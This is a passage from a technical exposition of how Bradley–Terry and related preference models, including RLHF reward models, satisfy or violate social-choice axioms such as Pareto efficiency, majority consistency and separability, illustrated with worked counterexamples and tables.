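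If one refits the model to win shares, as Rajkumar and Agarwal did, the swap proof works unchanged, and a must rank above b. But the theorem concerns raw counts, so the reviewers were right that it has little bearing on data with very uneven schedules. It is most useful for balanced data like those of the kidney study.

The last reviewer also noted that the Pareto theorem assumes a best fit exists. Suppose a has beaten everything, including b, and everything has beaten b. The data strongly support ranking a above b, but they violate Ford's condition, so no finite estimate exists. *Author Response* promised to state that the axiom applies only when an estimate exists. This makes the theorem correct but excludes the most one-sided data, which unanimous groups are likely to produce.

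A common remedy is to assume in advance that utilities follow a normal distribution around zero, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared utilities from the log-likelihood and ensures that the estimate is always finite. Swapping two utilities does not change that sum, so the Pareto proof still works. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that a form of monotonicity also holds under this assumption for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. However, *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) points out that the assumption gives a utility of exactly zero to any alternative that nobody has compared, which ranks it above every alternative with a negative utility.

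The same reviewer disputed Noothigattu and colleagues' description of monotonicity as a kind of participation incentive, which they based on the fact that answering a question can move the utilities only in the desired direction. The reviewer replied with an example from Elo ratings, the chess system based on a similar model. When a player rated 2000 meets one rated 100, the standard formula gives the weaker player about a 1 in 56,000 chance of winning. If luck makes the real chance 1 in 100, and a game can change a rating by at most 20 points, the stronger player loses about 0.2 points per game on average, so that player does better by not playing, even though every win raises the rating.

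*Author Response* replies that the incentive concerns voters who report comparisons, not the competitors being compared. This answers the Elo example, but the further claim that monotonicity gives voters "exactly this guarantee" goes too far. Suppose each pair has been compared ten times, a and b have split their comparisons evenly, and each has beaten c six times. The fit then ties a and b. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c is now asked only to compare b and c. An honest answer gives b another win, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts b about 0.05 above a, the voter's favourite. If the voter had not answered, a and b would have stayed tied. Monotonicity guarantees that the extra win does not lower b relative to either c or a.

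## Why fitted utilities can overrule majorities and merged data, 2020

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the same fitted utilities violate the other two axioms, pairwise majority consistency (PMC) and separability. PMC fails because of monotonicity. Each extra win raises an alternative's utility, and enough wins can raise it above the utility of a rival that beats it by majority.

### A majority order that the fit reverses

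The PMC counterexample from Noothigattu and colleagues has three alternatives and twenty-one comparisons. Alternative a beats each of b and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1, so the majority ranking is a, b, c. With a's utility set to zero, the Bradley–Terry fit gives b a utility of 0.316 and c a utility of −1.256, which puts b first. Thurstone–Mosteller gives 0.217 and −0.751, so it ranks the alternatives in the same order as Bradley–Terry.

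The reversal depends on how often b beat c. The table keeps the other results fixed, including c's single win over b.

| b's wins over c | Bradley–Terry utility of b | Utility of c | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.60 | a, b, c |
| 4 | 0 | −0.85 | a and b level, then c |
| 10 | 0.32 | −1.26 | b, a, c |
| 100 | 1.00 | −2.61 | b, a, c |

Predicted wins equal actual wins in a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives the exact point where b draws level. If a and b have equal utilities, the model expects a to win 2.5 of their five comparisons. Since a has six wins in all, the other 3.5 must come from its five comparisons with c, so the chance of beating c is 0.7 for a and therefore also for b. If b has k wins over c, its predicted and actual wins match when

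$$2.5 + 0.7(k+1) = 2 + k,$$

so k = 4. With more than four wins over c, b ranks above a. Under Thurstone–Mosteller the crossing comes slightly earlier, at about 3.9.

However often b beats c, its lead over a stays below log 4, or about 1.39. The model must still predict six wins for a, and at most five of them can be against c, so at least one must come from a's five comparisons with b.

The evidence for putting b first is also weak. The best fit makes the twenty-one answers only about 9% more probable than the best fit in which a and b tie. With a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the fitted utilities would be identical, but the best fit would make the answers about 7,000 times more probable than the best tied fit.

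The general theorem is that maximum likelihood estimation violates PMC whenever F is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable. The proof has four steps:

1. Let a split ten comparisons evenly with b and ten with c, and let b beat c by 100 to 1.
2. Reflecting a's position about the midpoint between b and c leaves the likelihood unchanged. Because the best fit is unique, a must lie exactly at the midpoint.
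3. The 100 wins put b above c, so the order is b, a, c. Under Bradley–Terry, a is 1.56 below b and 1.56 above c.
4. Now give a a tiny fraction of an extra win over each of the others. The majority order becomes a, b, c, but the utilities change continuously, so b is still first if the fraction is small enough.

The fractional wins, which puzzled a reviewer, are harmless because multiplying every count by the same number leaves the fit unchanged and can turn the fractions into whole numbers. Under Bradley–Terry, fractions aren't needed, since b still ranks first when a beats each of the others by one whole win, 6 to 5.

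### The same failure with equal numbers of comparisons

In the published example, people compared b with c eleven times and the other pairs only five times each. Ge and colleagues write that the 2020 results "strongly depend on varying the number of comparisons" between pairs, and present a PMC violation on balanced data as a difference in their own work. The published counterexamples do use uneven counts, but the violation doesn't need them. Suppose ten voters each compare all three pairs:

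| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Alternative a beats both b and c by 6 to 4, and b beats c by 9 to 1. The majority order is a, b, c, and a is the first choice of 60% of voters. In total, a has 12 wins, b has 13 and c has 5. Bradley–Terry ranks alternatives by total wins when the data are balanced, so it puts b first, with utilities of 0 for a, 0.15 for b and −1.03 for c. Thurstone–Mosteller also puts b first.

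Alternative b beats a only because c is included. Without c, a would beat b by 6 to 4 under any of these methods. The six voters who prefer a to b rank them next to each other, so each gives a only one more win than b, for a total lead of six. Three of the four voters who prefer b to a rank c between them, so each gives b two wins and a none. The fourth gives b one more win than a, which brings b's lead among these four voters to seven.

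Another reviewer asked whether the result holds for more than three alternatives, since the proofs use only three. An axiom has to hold on every input, so a counterexample with three alternatives is enough to refute it, but larger ones are easy to build. If the voter with the ranking c, b, a puts a new alternative d first and the other nine voters put it last, then a, b and c each gain nine wins. So b still leads a by one win, and the majority order becomes a, b, c, d.

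### How often it happens

Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how common these violations are by sampling three-alternative datasets whose majority order is a, b, c. They drew the winning shares of a against b, a against c and b against c uniformly between 50% and 100%. Thurstone–Mosteller violated PMC in 17.8% of the datasets and Bradley–Terry in 16.6%.

They give only the sampled rates, but the Bradley–Terry rate can be derived exactly from the order of total wins; the derivation here is not from their paper. Sampling shares treats every pair as equally often compared, so the data are balanced. Let x, y and z be the majority margins in a's contest with b, a's contest with c and b's contest with c, each measured as the winner's share minus the loser's. The margins are then uniform between 0 and 1. Per comparison of each pair, wins minus losses are x + y for a, z − x for b and −y − z for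 c. The fitted order departs from the majority order in two cases:

- b passes a when z > 2x + y.
- c passes b when x > y + 2z.

The two cases cannot occur together, and c can never pass a. For a given z, the points (x, y) that meet the first condition form a triangle with sides z/2 and z next to the right angle, so its area is z²/4. The volume of the whole region is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{z^2}{4}\,dz = \frac{1}{12}.$$

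The other region has the same volume by symmetry, so the total is exactly 1/6, or 16.7%, in line with the sampled figure.

The first condition also explains the earlier examples. For the ten voters, x and y are both 0.2 and z is 0.8, which exceeds 2x + y = 0.6. When b has four wins over c in the table above, z is 0.6, so a and b tie.

The figure of one dataset in six comes from a uniform sample and is not a forecast for real data. The sample treats the three margins as unrelated, so it contains many datasets where Rajkumar and Agarwal's low-noise condition fails, which is where the violations occur. If people answer according to a Bradley–Terry model, a's margin over c is at least as large as b's margin over c, so b cannot pass a once there are enough comparisons. Because only the relative sizes of the margins matter, halving all three changes neither condition, and an electorate with narrow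 majorities is no less prone to violations than one with wide ones.

### Merging two datasets

Noothigattu and colleagues' counterexample to separability uses two datasets that agree about a and c but include different comparisons with b. The table gives the results and the fitted utilities, with a's utility set to zero.

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 12 to 8 |
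| c against b | 100 to 1 | – | 100 to 1 |
| b against a | – | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Bradley–Terry: b | −5.01 | 4.61 | 1.95 |
| Bradley–Terry: c | −0.41 | −0.41 | 3.90 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller: b | −2.58 | 2.33 | 0.99 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller: c | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.97 |

Models fitted to each dataset separately rank a above c, but the model fitted to the merged data ranks c far above a. The merged Bradley–Terry model gives a only a 2% chance of beating c, although a won 12 of their 20 comparisons (60%). Each separate dataset compares b with only one of the other two, so the fit can match every observed win rate exactly. In the merged data, c's large margin over b and b's large margin over a together imply that c is much better than a, and they outweigh a's narrow lead over c in direct comparisons.

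The general theorem has the same conditions as the one for PMC, and its proof is similar. The proof starts from an even split between a and c, where the merged fit has the order c, b, a, and then shifts the split towards a by too little to change this order. Csató describes reversals of this kind in tournaments as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

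Noothigattu and colleagues consider the merged result "perfectly sensible", and it is if both datasets measure the same thing. Someone who saw only the first dataset would have no reason to think that b is better than a, and the second supplies that reason. The case is different if the datasets come from two groups with different values. The fit to one group's data ranks a first, c second and b a distant third, while the fit to the other's ranks b far ahead of a and c. Both fits put a slightly above c, but pooling the data puts c far above a.

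Under Bradley–Terry, this example requires an uneven schedule. When both datasets are balanced, the model ranks by total wins in each. The merged dataset is also balanced, even if one source is larger, and its win counts are the sums of the separate counts. If a has more wins than c in both datasets, it also has more in the merged one, so Bradley–Terry is separable on balanced data.

Thurstone–Mosteller isn't separable, because it doesn't always rank alternatives by total wins on balanced data. For three alternatives and balanced data, Noothigattu and colleagues found that it violated separability in about 1.5% of randomly drawn pairs of datasets; the rate for Bradley–Terry is zero. Thurstone–Mosteller's rate rises with the number of alternatives, since more pairs can change order.

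### No method meets both axioms

One of the reviewers of Noothigattu and colleagues asked whether any method satisfies all four axioms, or whether the failures reveal a more general conflict. There is a conflict between PMC and separability. Take two groups of three voters:

| | Two voters | One voter | Majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | a, b, c | b, c, a | a, b, c |
| Second group | c, a, b | b, c, a | c, a, b |

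A method that satisfies PMC puts a above b in both groups, so separability requires it to put a above b for all six voters together. Two of the six voters hold each of the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, so replacing a with b, b with c and c with a throughout gives the same six voters. The same argument with the names replaced therefore requires b above c, and replacing them again requires c above a, but no ranking can meet all three requirements.

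This proof assumes that PMC requires the majority ranking itself. The formal definition in the 2020 paper also allows ties, so a useless method that always ranks all alternatives as equal would satisfy all four axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a related proof for elections with a single winner. Any method that always elects the Condorcet winner can choose the same candidate in two districts and a different one when the districts are combined. Rules that award points by position avoid this problem because points add up. H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that they are the only rules that avoid it, if voters and candidates are treated equally and a large enough group can always outweigh a smaller one.

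A weaker form of separability is compatible with PMC. It requires only that when two datasets yield the same complete ranking, the merged dataset yields that ranking too. Condorcet's method, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual votes, satisfies this axiom because a ranking with the most agreement in both datasets also has the most in total. The counterexample above does not violate it, because the two datasets put b in different places.

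### Whether a ranking should follow majorities

Noothigattu and colleagues do not regard either failure as a serious defect. They call Pareto efficiency and monotonicity central requirements, but say that PMC and separability are "not as universally desirable". They see the PMC example as a trade-off, where the model reflects a strong preference for b over c but overrules a narrow majority for a over b.

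Others consider majorities more important. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, say that a desirable rule should satisfy pairwise majority consistency (PMC) or at least one of two related axioms. One requires the rule to rank first any option that more than half the voters put first, and the other requires it to rank the Condorcet winner first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Across the five rankings, red has seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two, so the Borda count picks red. The paper calls this counterintuitive, since three of the five prefer blue to everything else.

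The usual argument for following the majority is stability. If a group adopts red, most of its members would vote to replace it with blue, and no majority would vote to change back. The argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of the Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable options and can undervalue what a majority wants most.

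Rejecting every method that violates PMC would exclude much of voting theory, including every rule that awards points by position. Condorcet's election with eighty-one voters shows why these rules violate the axiom. Peter, the Condorcet winner, has 31 first places and 39 second places, Paul has 39 and 31, and each has 11 third places. Paul therefore leads Peter by eight times the difference between the points for first and second place, so Peter could outscore Paul only if second place were worth more than first. The mathematician Peter Fishburn proved more generally in 1974 that, for any number of candidates from three upwards, there is an election in which every such rule gives all but one of the Condorcet winner's rivals a higher score than the winner.

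The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an argument by the mathematician Donald Saari the most persuasive case against always electing the Condorcet winner. Saari removes groups of voters whose rankings form a symmetrical cycle, because he argues that their opinions cancel out. In Condorcet's election this removes 33 voters, and the remaining 48 prefer Paul to Peter by 28 to 20. Peter's majority of one therefore came entirely from the removed voters, who as a group favoured no candidate.

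The ten-voter example contains no such group to remove, but adding one has a similar effect. Suppose we add nine voters, three with each of the rankings a > c > b, c > b > a and b > a > c. Each alternative gains nine wins, so b still leads a by one win and the Bradley–Terry order does not change. But b now beats a by 10 to 9 and becomes the Condorcet winner, even though the nine added voters, as a group, treat the three alternatives symmetrically. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that every method that always elects the Condorcet winner can be affected in this way. A defender of majorities can reply that the nine are not neutral between a and b, since six of them prefer b. The axioms do not settle this disagreement over whether a symmetrical cycle counts as a tie or as three separate majorities.

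PMC also conflicts with giving minorities a proportional say. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a family of methods intended to give groups influence in proportion to their size, and proves that these methods violate PMC except in a limiting case. Kahng and colleagues showed that a rule that satisfies PMC can also give the wrong ranking when software predicts the votes, because small errors can reverse a majority.

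### A lopsided count is not an intense preference

The argument that the fitted models respect "strong" preferences is less convincing when the data come from many people. If one person chooses b over c ten times out of eleven, a random utility model can reasonably assign b a much higher utility than c, relative to the noise in that person's choices. If eleven people answer once each and ten choose b, those ten may prefer it only slightly. The table gives two sets of satisfaction scores, from 0 to 10, that both produce the ten voters' rankings.

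| | Case 1: a | b | c | Case 2: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Each of the three | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| The last voter | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 45 | 37 | 60 | 93 | 13 |

In case 1, the majority strongly wants a, and the others would hardly mind getting it. In case 2, the majority would be almost as happy with b, while the others strongly object to a. Every comparison has the same result in both cases, so the fitted utilities are identical and b wins. Overruling the majority cuts total satisfaction by half in case 1 and raises it by more than half in case 2.

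*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* judges RLHF by a similar standard, average usefulness across users. It proves that the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training data come from the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF. By the standard of average usefulness, violating PMC is not in itself a fault, since the majority's choice in case 2 has the lower average. But a 9 to 1 vote for b over c is no evidence that case 2 holds. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to ask how strong each person's preference is, or assume how that strength affects people's answers.

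## The same axioms applied to language-model reward models, 2023 to 2026

The 2020 theorems concern models that give every alternative its own utility. A reward model cannot do this because it must score responses that nobody has compared. It computes each reward from features of the prompt and the response, so all responses share the same parameters. Some of the earlier results carry over to reward models, but the result on Pareto efficiency, the least controversial of the four axioms, does not.

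### The Borda identity and the majority order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated Zermelo's result about balanced schedules for RLHF. Their subject is *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. The identity of the person answering is one example. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a beats b when the context is drawn at random. They assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a free utility for each of the m alternatives. They also add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared utilities, so that a finite fit always exists. Setting the derivative to zero gives

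$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b \neq a} F(u_a - u_b) + \frac{\lambda\, m(m-1)}{2}\, u_a.$$

The left-hand side is a's Borda total. The penalty term also increases with u_a, so Zermelo's argument still applies and the utilities follow the Borda order.

The paper illustrates the result with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, while students who need the grant lose a great deal if the answer omits it. If 80% of users prefer the answer that omits the grant, that answer gets the higher reward, however large the loss to the other 20%. Fitting rewards to numerical ratings by least squares would recover each answer's average usefulness, but comparisons do not contain that information.

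To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In an Anthropic dataset that mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, wide distributions showed where the two aims conflict. Scoring responses with wide distributions cautiously made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's refusals.

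Because the Borda count violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), a reward model with free utilities violates it too. Ge and colleagues attribute the PMC violation reported in 2020 to unequal numbers of comparisons. This explanation fits the printed counterexample but not the balanced datasets that Noothigattu and colleagues sampled. It fits separability better, since Bradley–Terry violates that axiom only on unbalanced data.

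### Rewards computed from shared features

In 2024 Ge and colleagues gave the first proof that a fitted reward model can reverse a unanimous preference. They describe each response c by a list of d numbers, x_c, and compute its reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, r(c) = θ·x_c. This corresponds to a neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each voter also has a list of weights and ranks every response by the weighted sum it gives, so the data are balanced. Ge and colleagues call this setting *linear social choice*. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is a case of linear social choice whenever people's utilities have this linear form.

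A linear reward can produce only some rankings. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so no weight produces any of the other four possible rankings. Ge and colleagues therefore require PMC only when some θ produces the majority ranking. Pareto efficiency needs no such exception, because if every voter ranks a above b, any voter's own weights define a linear reward that does the same.

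For each voter who prefers a to b, the fit incurs a loss ℓ(r(b) − r(a)). Ge and colleagues proved that minimising the total loss violates both axioms if ℓ is nonnegative and meets two conditions:

- Somewhere ℓ is lower than it is at zero, so the fit can gain by separating responses.
- Either ℓ is convex and never decreases, or it is strictly convex.

Logistic, hinge and exponential losses all qualify. For logistic loss, the counterexample works as follows:

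1. Place three responses at a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two-thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a.
2. The best fit has equal gaps of about 0.47 between a and b and between b and c. The only weights that give these gaps are θ = (0.47, 0).
3. Add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b are lower by a small ε on the first feature, and the copy of c is at c′ = (−ε, ε/2).
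4. Every voter prefers c′ to c. With weights of (1/4, 1), the majority gives c′ a utility of ε/4 and c zero. With weights of (−1, 0), the minority gives c′ a utility of ε.
5. If ε is small enough, the copies barely change the fit. The weights stay near (0.47, 0), and c′ gets a reward of about −0.47ε, below c.

The majority ranking also puts c′ above c, so the same example violates PMC. The published proof assigns the majority the weights (1, 1), under which c would beat c′. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains a wrong value and that correcting it restores the result. One value that works is (1/4, 1).

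The 2020 proof of Pareto efficiency swaps two utilities and shows that the fit improves. That swap is impossible here because two weights determine all six rewards, and no pair of weights exchanges the rewards of c and c′ while keeping the other four fixed. The unanimous votes for c′ also have little influence on the fit. Since c and c′ are only about ε apart, moderate weights can separate their rewards only slightly, so the loss on that pair stays close to its value for a tie.

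The Borda identity fails for the same reason. Write W_c for the number of comparisons that c won and Ŵ_c for the number that the model predicts. With shared weights, the derivative of the logistic loss is zero when

$$\sum_c \bigl(W_c - \hat W_c\bigr)\, x_c = 0.$$

When each response has its own freely fitted utility, maximum-likelihood fitting of the Bradley-Terry model makes every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When utilities depend on d features instead, fitting imposes only d conditions, however many responses there are, so individual responses can have far more or far fewer wins than the model predicts.

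### One voter with a limit on the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found a simpler example with one voter and three responses, but it adds the restriction that θ must have length 1. One set of numbers that fits their conditions has responses a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), and voter weights (0.5, 1). The voter's utilities are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the ranking is a, c, b. The table compares the voter's direction with the direction that minimises the logistic loss.

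| Weights | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's own, scaled to length 1: (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| Best fit of length 1: (1.00, 0.06) | 1.00 | 0 | −0.09 | 1.34 |

The best fit ranks c last, although the only voter prefers c to b. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is about one unit away from both b and c. Pointing θ towards a widens the reward gaps in those two comparisons and lowers the loss by 0.40, while misranking b and c adds only 0.07 because they are 0.14 apart.

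Swapping the rewards of b and c would correct the mistake. In this example, the weights that do this have a length of about 2.3, which exceeds the limit. Without the limit, multiplying the voter's own weights by a large enough number would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, with all three responses in the right order.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a finite budget. Comparisons with long difference vectors, or in directions that many other comparisons share, have more influence over its allocation. A penalty on the squared length of θ has the same effect, and at the right strength it gives exactly the fit in the table. But with free utilities, the Pareto proof still holds under such a penalty.

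Disagreement between voters can limit the size of the weights even without an explicit limit. If some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss contains a term for each preference, and a large reward gap in either direction makes one of those terms large. When the disputed pairs cover every direction in feature space, the weights cannot grow without bound. This happens in the counterexample of Ge and colleagues, where the two groups disagree about every pair except c and c′.

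### Larger models

Hollender and Kraiczy tested whether a linear reward is too simple by keeping the voters linear and allowing more flexible rewards. They also think of the voters as principles rather than people, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where written principles guide the comparisons. Many people rarely all prefer the same response, but one response can easily beat another on each of three principles.

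A small linear case illustrates the idea of their proof. Suppose two voters judge responses only by helpfulness, one judges only by harmlessness, and all three compare every pair. The table gives a variant of their construction with round numbers.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.011 |
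| 3 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 3 | −5 | 6 | 0.87 |

The Bradley–Terry fit has weights of −0.56 for helpfulness and −0.51 for harmlessness. Response 2 is better than response 1 on both principles and won five comparisons to response 1's two, but the fit gives it a lower reward. Fitting a free utility to each response would have ranked response 2 well above response 1.

The negative weights arise because responses 3 and 4 gain helpfulness but lose more harmlessness. The majority that favors helpfulness wins every disputed pair by 2 to 1. Fitting that margin requires moderate gaps between the rewards, and these weights come closest to producing them. The evidence for the negative weights is slight, because weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness would respect the unanimous preference and make the answers only about 3% less probable.

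Confusing responses 1 and 2 can matter even though they are nearly identical, because developers use the reward to train a language model, and training can lead to responses far from those in the data. With these weights, the language model would earn more reward by becoming both less helpful and less harmless.

Hollender and Kraiczy use k(k + 1) + 2 responses to rule out polynomial rewards of degree k. They place the responses so that only one polynomial of that degree can produce the best-fitting rewards. It is −x − y, where x and y are the two features, but both groups of voters want more of one feature. The result holds for every degree, with just two features and three voters, and PMC fails too. It covers strictly convex, differentiable losses that are bounded below and increasing at zero, such as logistic loss.

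Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto efficiency also fails for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the standard kind that output zero for negative inputs. For any fixed width of at least two, there is some finite limit on the network's parameters and some dataset for which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They fix the model first and then construct a dataset on which it fails, so a large enough network could still fit any particular dataset correctly. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to fixed-size transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

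### Evenly spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that the linear fit satisfies Pareto efficiency when the difference vectors between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions of feature space equally often. Balanced data alone do not guarantee this, since the counterexamples above are balanced. The theorem covers any loss that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero, provided that at least two voters have different directions.

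With such data, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's weights. A smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose every voter prefers to move in some direction x, but the fitted reward does not increase in that direction. Tilting θ towards x while keeping its length would then reduce its angle to every voter's weights, so the original θ did not minimize the loss. The argument holds for any direction x, so the guarantee also covers pairs that nobody has compared.

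For logistic loss, one can calculate the direction of the fit exactly. Splitting the loss into two parts gives

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) = -\tfrac{z}{2} + \tfrac12\bigl[\log(1+e^{-z}) + \log(1+e^{z})\bigr].$$

The bracket is the same for z and −z, so its sum over all directions depends only on the length of θ. The first part sums to a negative multiple of θ·(v₁ + … + v_n), where v_i is voter i's list of weights scaled to length 1, so the best θ points along the average of the scaled weights. In this ideal case, fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons is equivalent to scaling people's weights to give everyone the same influence, then averaging them as the Moral Machine system did.

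The average also shows why PMC still fails, as Hollender and Kraiczy prove for strictly convex losses. Suppose 60% of voters share one direction and 40% share another at right angles to it. PMC requires the reward to match the majority's preference in every dispute, but the average matches the minority's in 37% of them, as in the calculation by Feffer and colleagues. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here, because it would make the output jump from one group's direction to the other's as one group's share passes one half, whereas a compromise changes gradually.

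Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference vector before computing the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if the lengths differ, Pareto efficiency can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Spreading the directions evenly is harder, because language models describe text with hundreds or thousands of features, and covering that space could require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem covers only the ideal case, so how close to even the data must be is an open question.

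### Methods built to satisfy the axioms

Ge and colleagues first tried a loss in which each pair contributes a single term, for the majority's choice. With this loss, the linear fit satisfies PMC whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. Duchi and colleagues had taken a similar approach to search results in 2013, when they applied a loss only to the net margin.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) used majority verdicts in the same way for free utilities. Nasipuri and colleagues write that weighting the Bradley–Terry loss by those verdicts turns it into Copeland's rule. This follows from the Borda identity, because when each pair counts once, as a win for the majority's choice, an alternative's total wins equal its number of majority victories.

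Xiao and colleagues also proved that ordinary RLHF satisfies PMC if a single evaluator labels each comparison, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). With free utilities and one answer for every pair, RLHF ranks alternatives by total wins. If the answers form a ranking, this reproduces it, because the top alternative has beaten all the others, the next has beaten all but one, and so on. But each "majority" is then one person, who may disagree with most of the population. For the ten voters, asking one randomly chosen voter about each pair would match the true majority on all three pairs only 32% of the time.

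Ge and colleagues proved that when rewards are linear, every method that uses only majority verdicts violates Pareto efficiency. Their example has four features and nine responses. Eight of the responses score 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and the ninth, a compromise, scores 0.2 on all four. The compromise can never come first, because its reward is at most 0.8 times the size of the largest weight, and one of the other eight earns that weight in full. Yet all five voters rank the compromise second, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Whichever response the method places above the compromise, there is another electorate with the same majorities in which every voter prefers the compromise to that response. Because the method uses only majorities, it produces the same ranking for that electorate and so contradicts a unanimous preference.

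The proposed *leximax Copeland* rule fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority victories. The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and PMC, and it runs in polynomial time. It requires every voter's ranking to come from a linear reward. If no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, the rule returns nothing.

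Nasipuri and colleagues dropped that requirement in October 2026. They add an adjustment to each response's linear reward, which they call *slack*, and use linear programming to find the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. If the majorities contain cycles, the program drops some majority verdicts until no cycles remain, but keeps all the unanimous ones. It still ranks any Condorcet winner first.

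Slack in effect gives each response back part of its own utility, which makes the axioms attainable. It has the same limitation as free utilities, since a new response has no slack, so Nasipuri and colleagues score responses with only the linear part. A second version of the program also penalises the pairs this part gets wrong.

They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation. For each of 500 questions, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. A text-embedding model turned each of the 2,000 statements, together with its question, into 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part of each reward reversed a preference.

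| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 s |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 s |
| Least slack, with a penalty for reversed pairs | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 s |

The first row is evidence that linear Bradley–Terry models reverse unanimous preferences on real data, though not often. The improvement in the other rows is large, but it was measured on the same preferences that the programs used as constraints. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a method fitted directly to those pairs can get most of them right without ranking new statements any better.

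### Monotonicity and separability

The monotonicity theorem also no longer holds when responses share features. The table shows a Bradley–Terry reward model with two features, detail and accuracy. People have compared only two pairs: response A with B, which is equally accurate but less detailed, and B with C, which is equally detailed but less accurate. They preferred B to C by 3 to 1.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Reward when A beat B by 6 to 4 | Reward when A beat B by 12 to 4 |
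|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1.22 | 3.30 |

If A wins six more comparisons against B, A falls from first place to second, behind D. The model attributes those wins to detail, and D has more detail than A, although it has never been compared with anything. The extra wins cannot shrink the gap between A and B, because the first step of the 2020 proof does not require that each alternative's utility can vary independently. The later steps do require this, because they change one alternative's utility while holding the others fixed.

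Whether this is a defect depends on the features. Crediting D for detail is the kind of generalisation reward models are meant to make, and it would be correct if people valued detail that much. But the training data contain no detailed but inaccurate responses, so the model's high score for D is an extrapolation.

Ge and colleagues studied a weaker axiom, *winner monotonicity*, which requires a response that ranks first to stay first if a voter moves it up. Leximax Copeland satisfies this axiom. In the example above, the linear Bradley–Terry fit violates even this axiom if it is applied to comparison counts.

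Separability fails for linear rewards on unbalanced data, because a linear model with a separate feature for each response is equivalent to one with free utilities. But the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies separability on evenly spread comparisons of equal length. The fitted weights then point in the same direction as the sum of the voters' scaled weights. Merging two datasets adds their sums, so if both sums favour a over b, the total does too.

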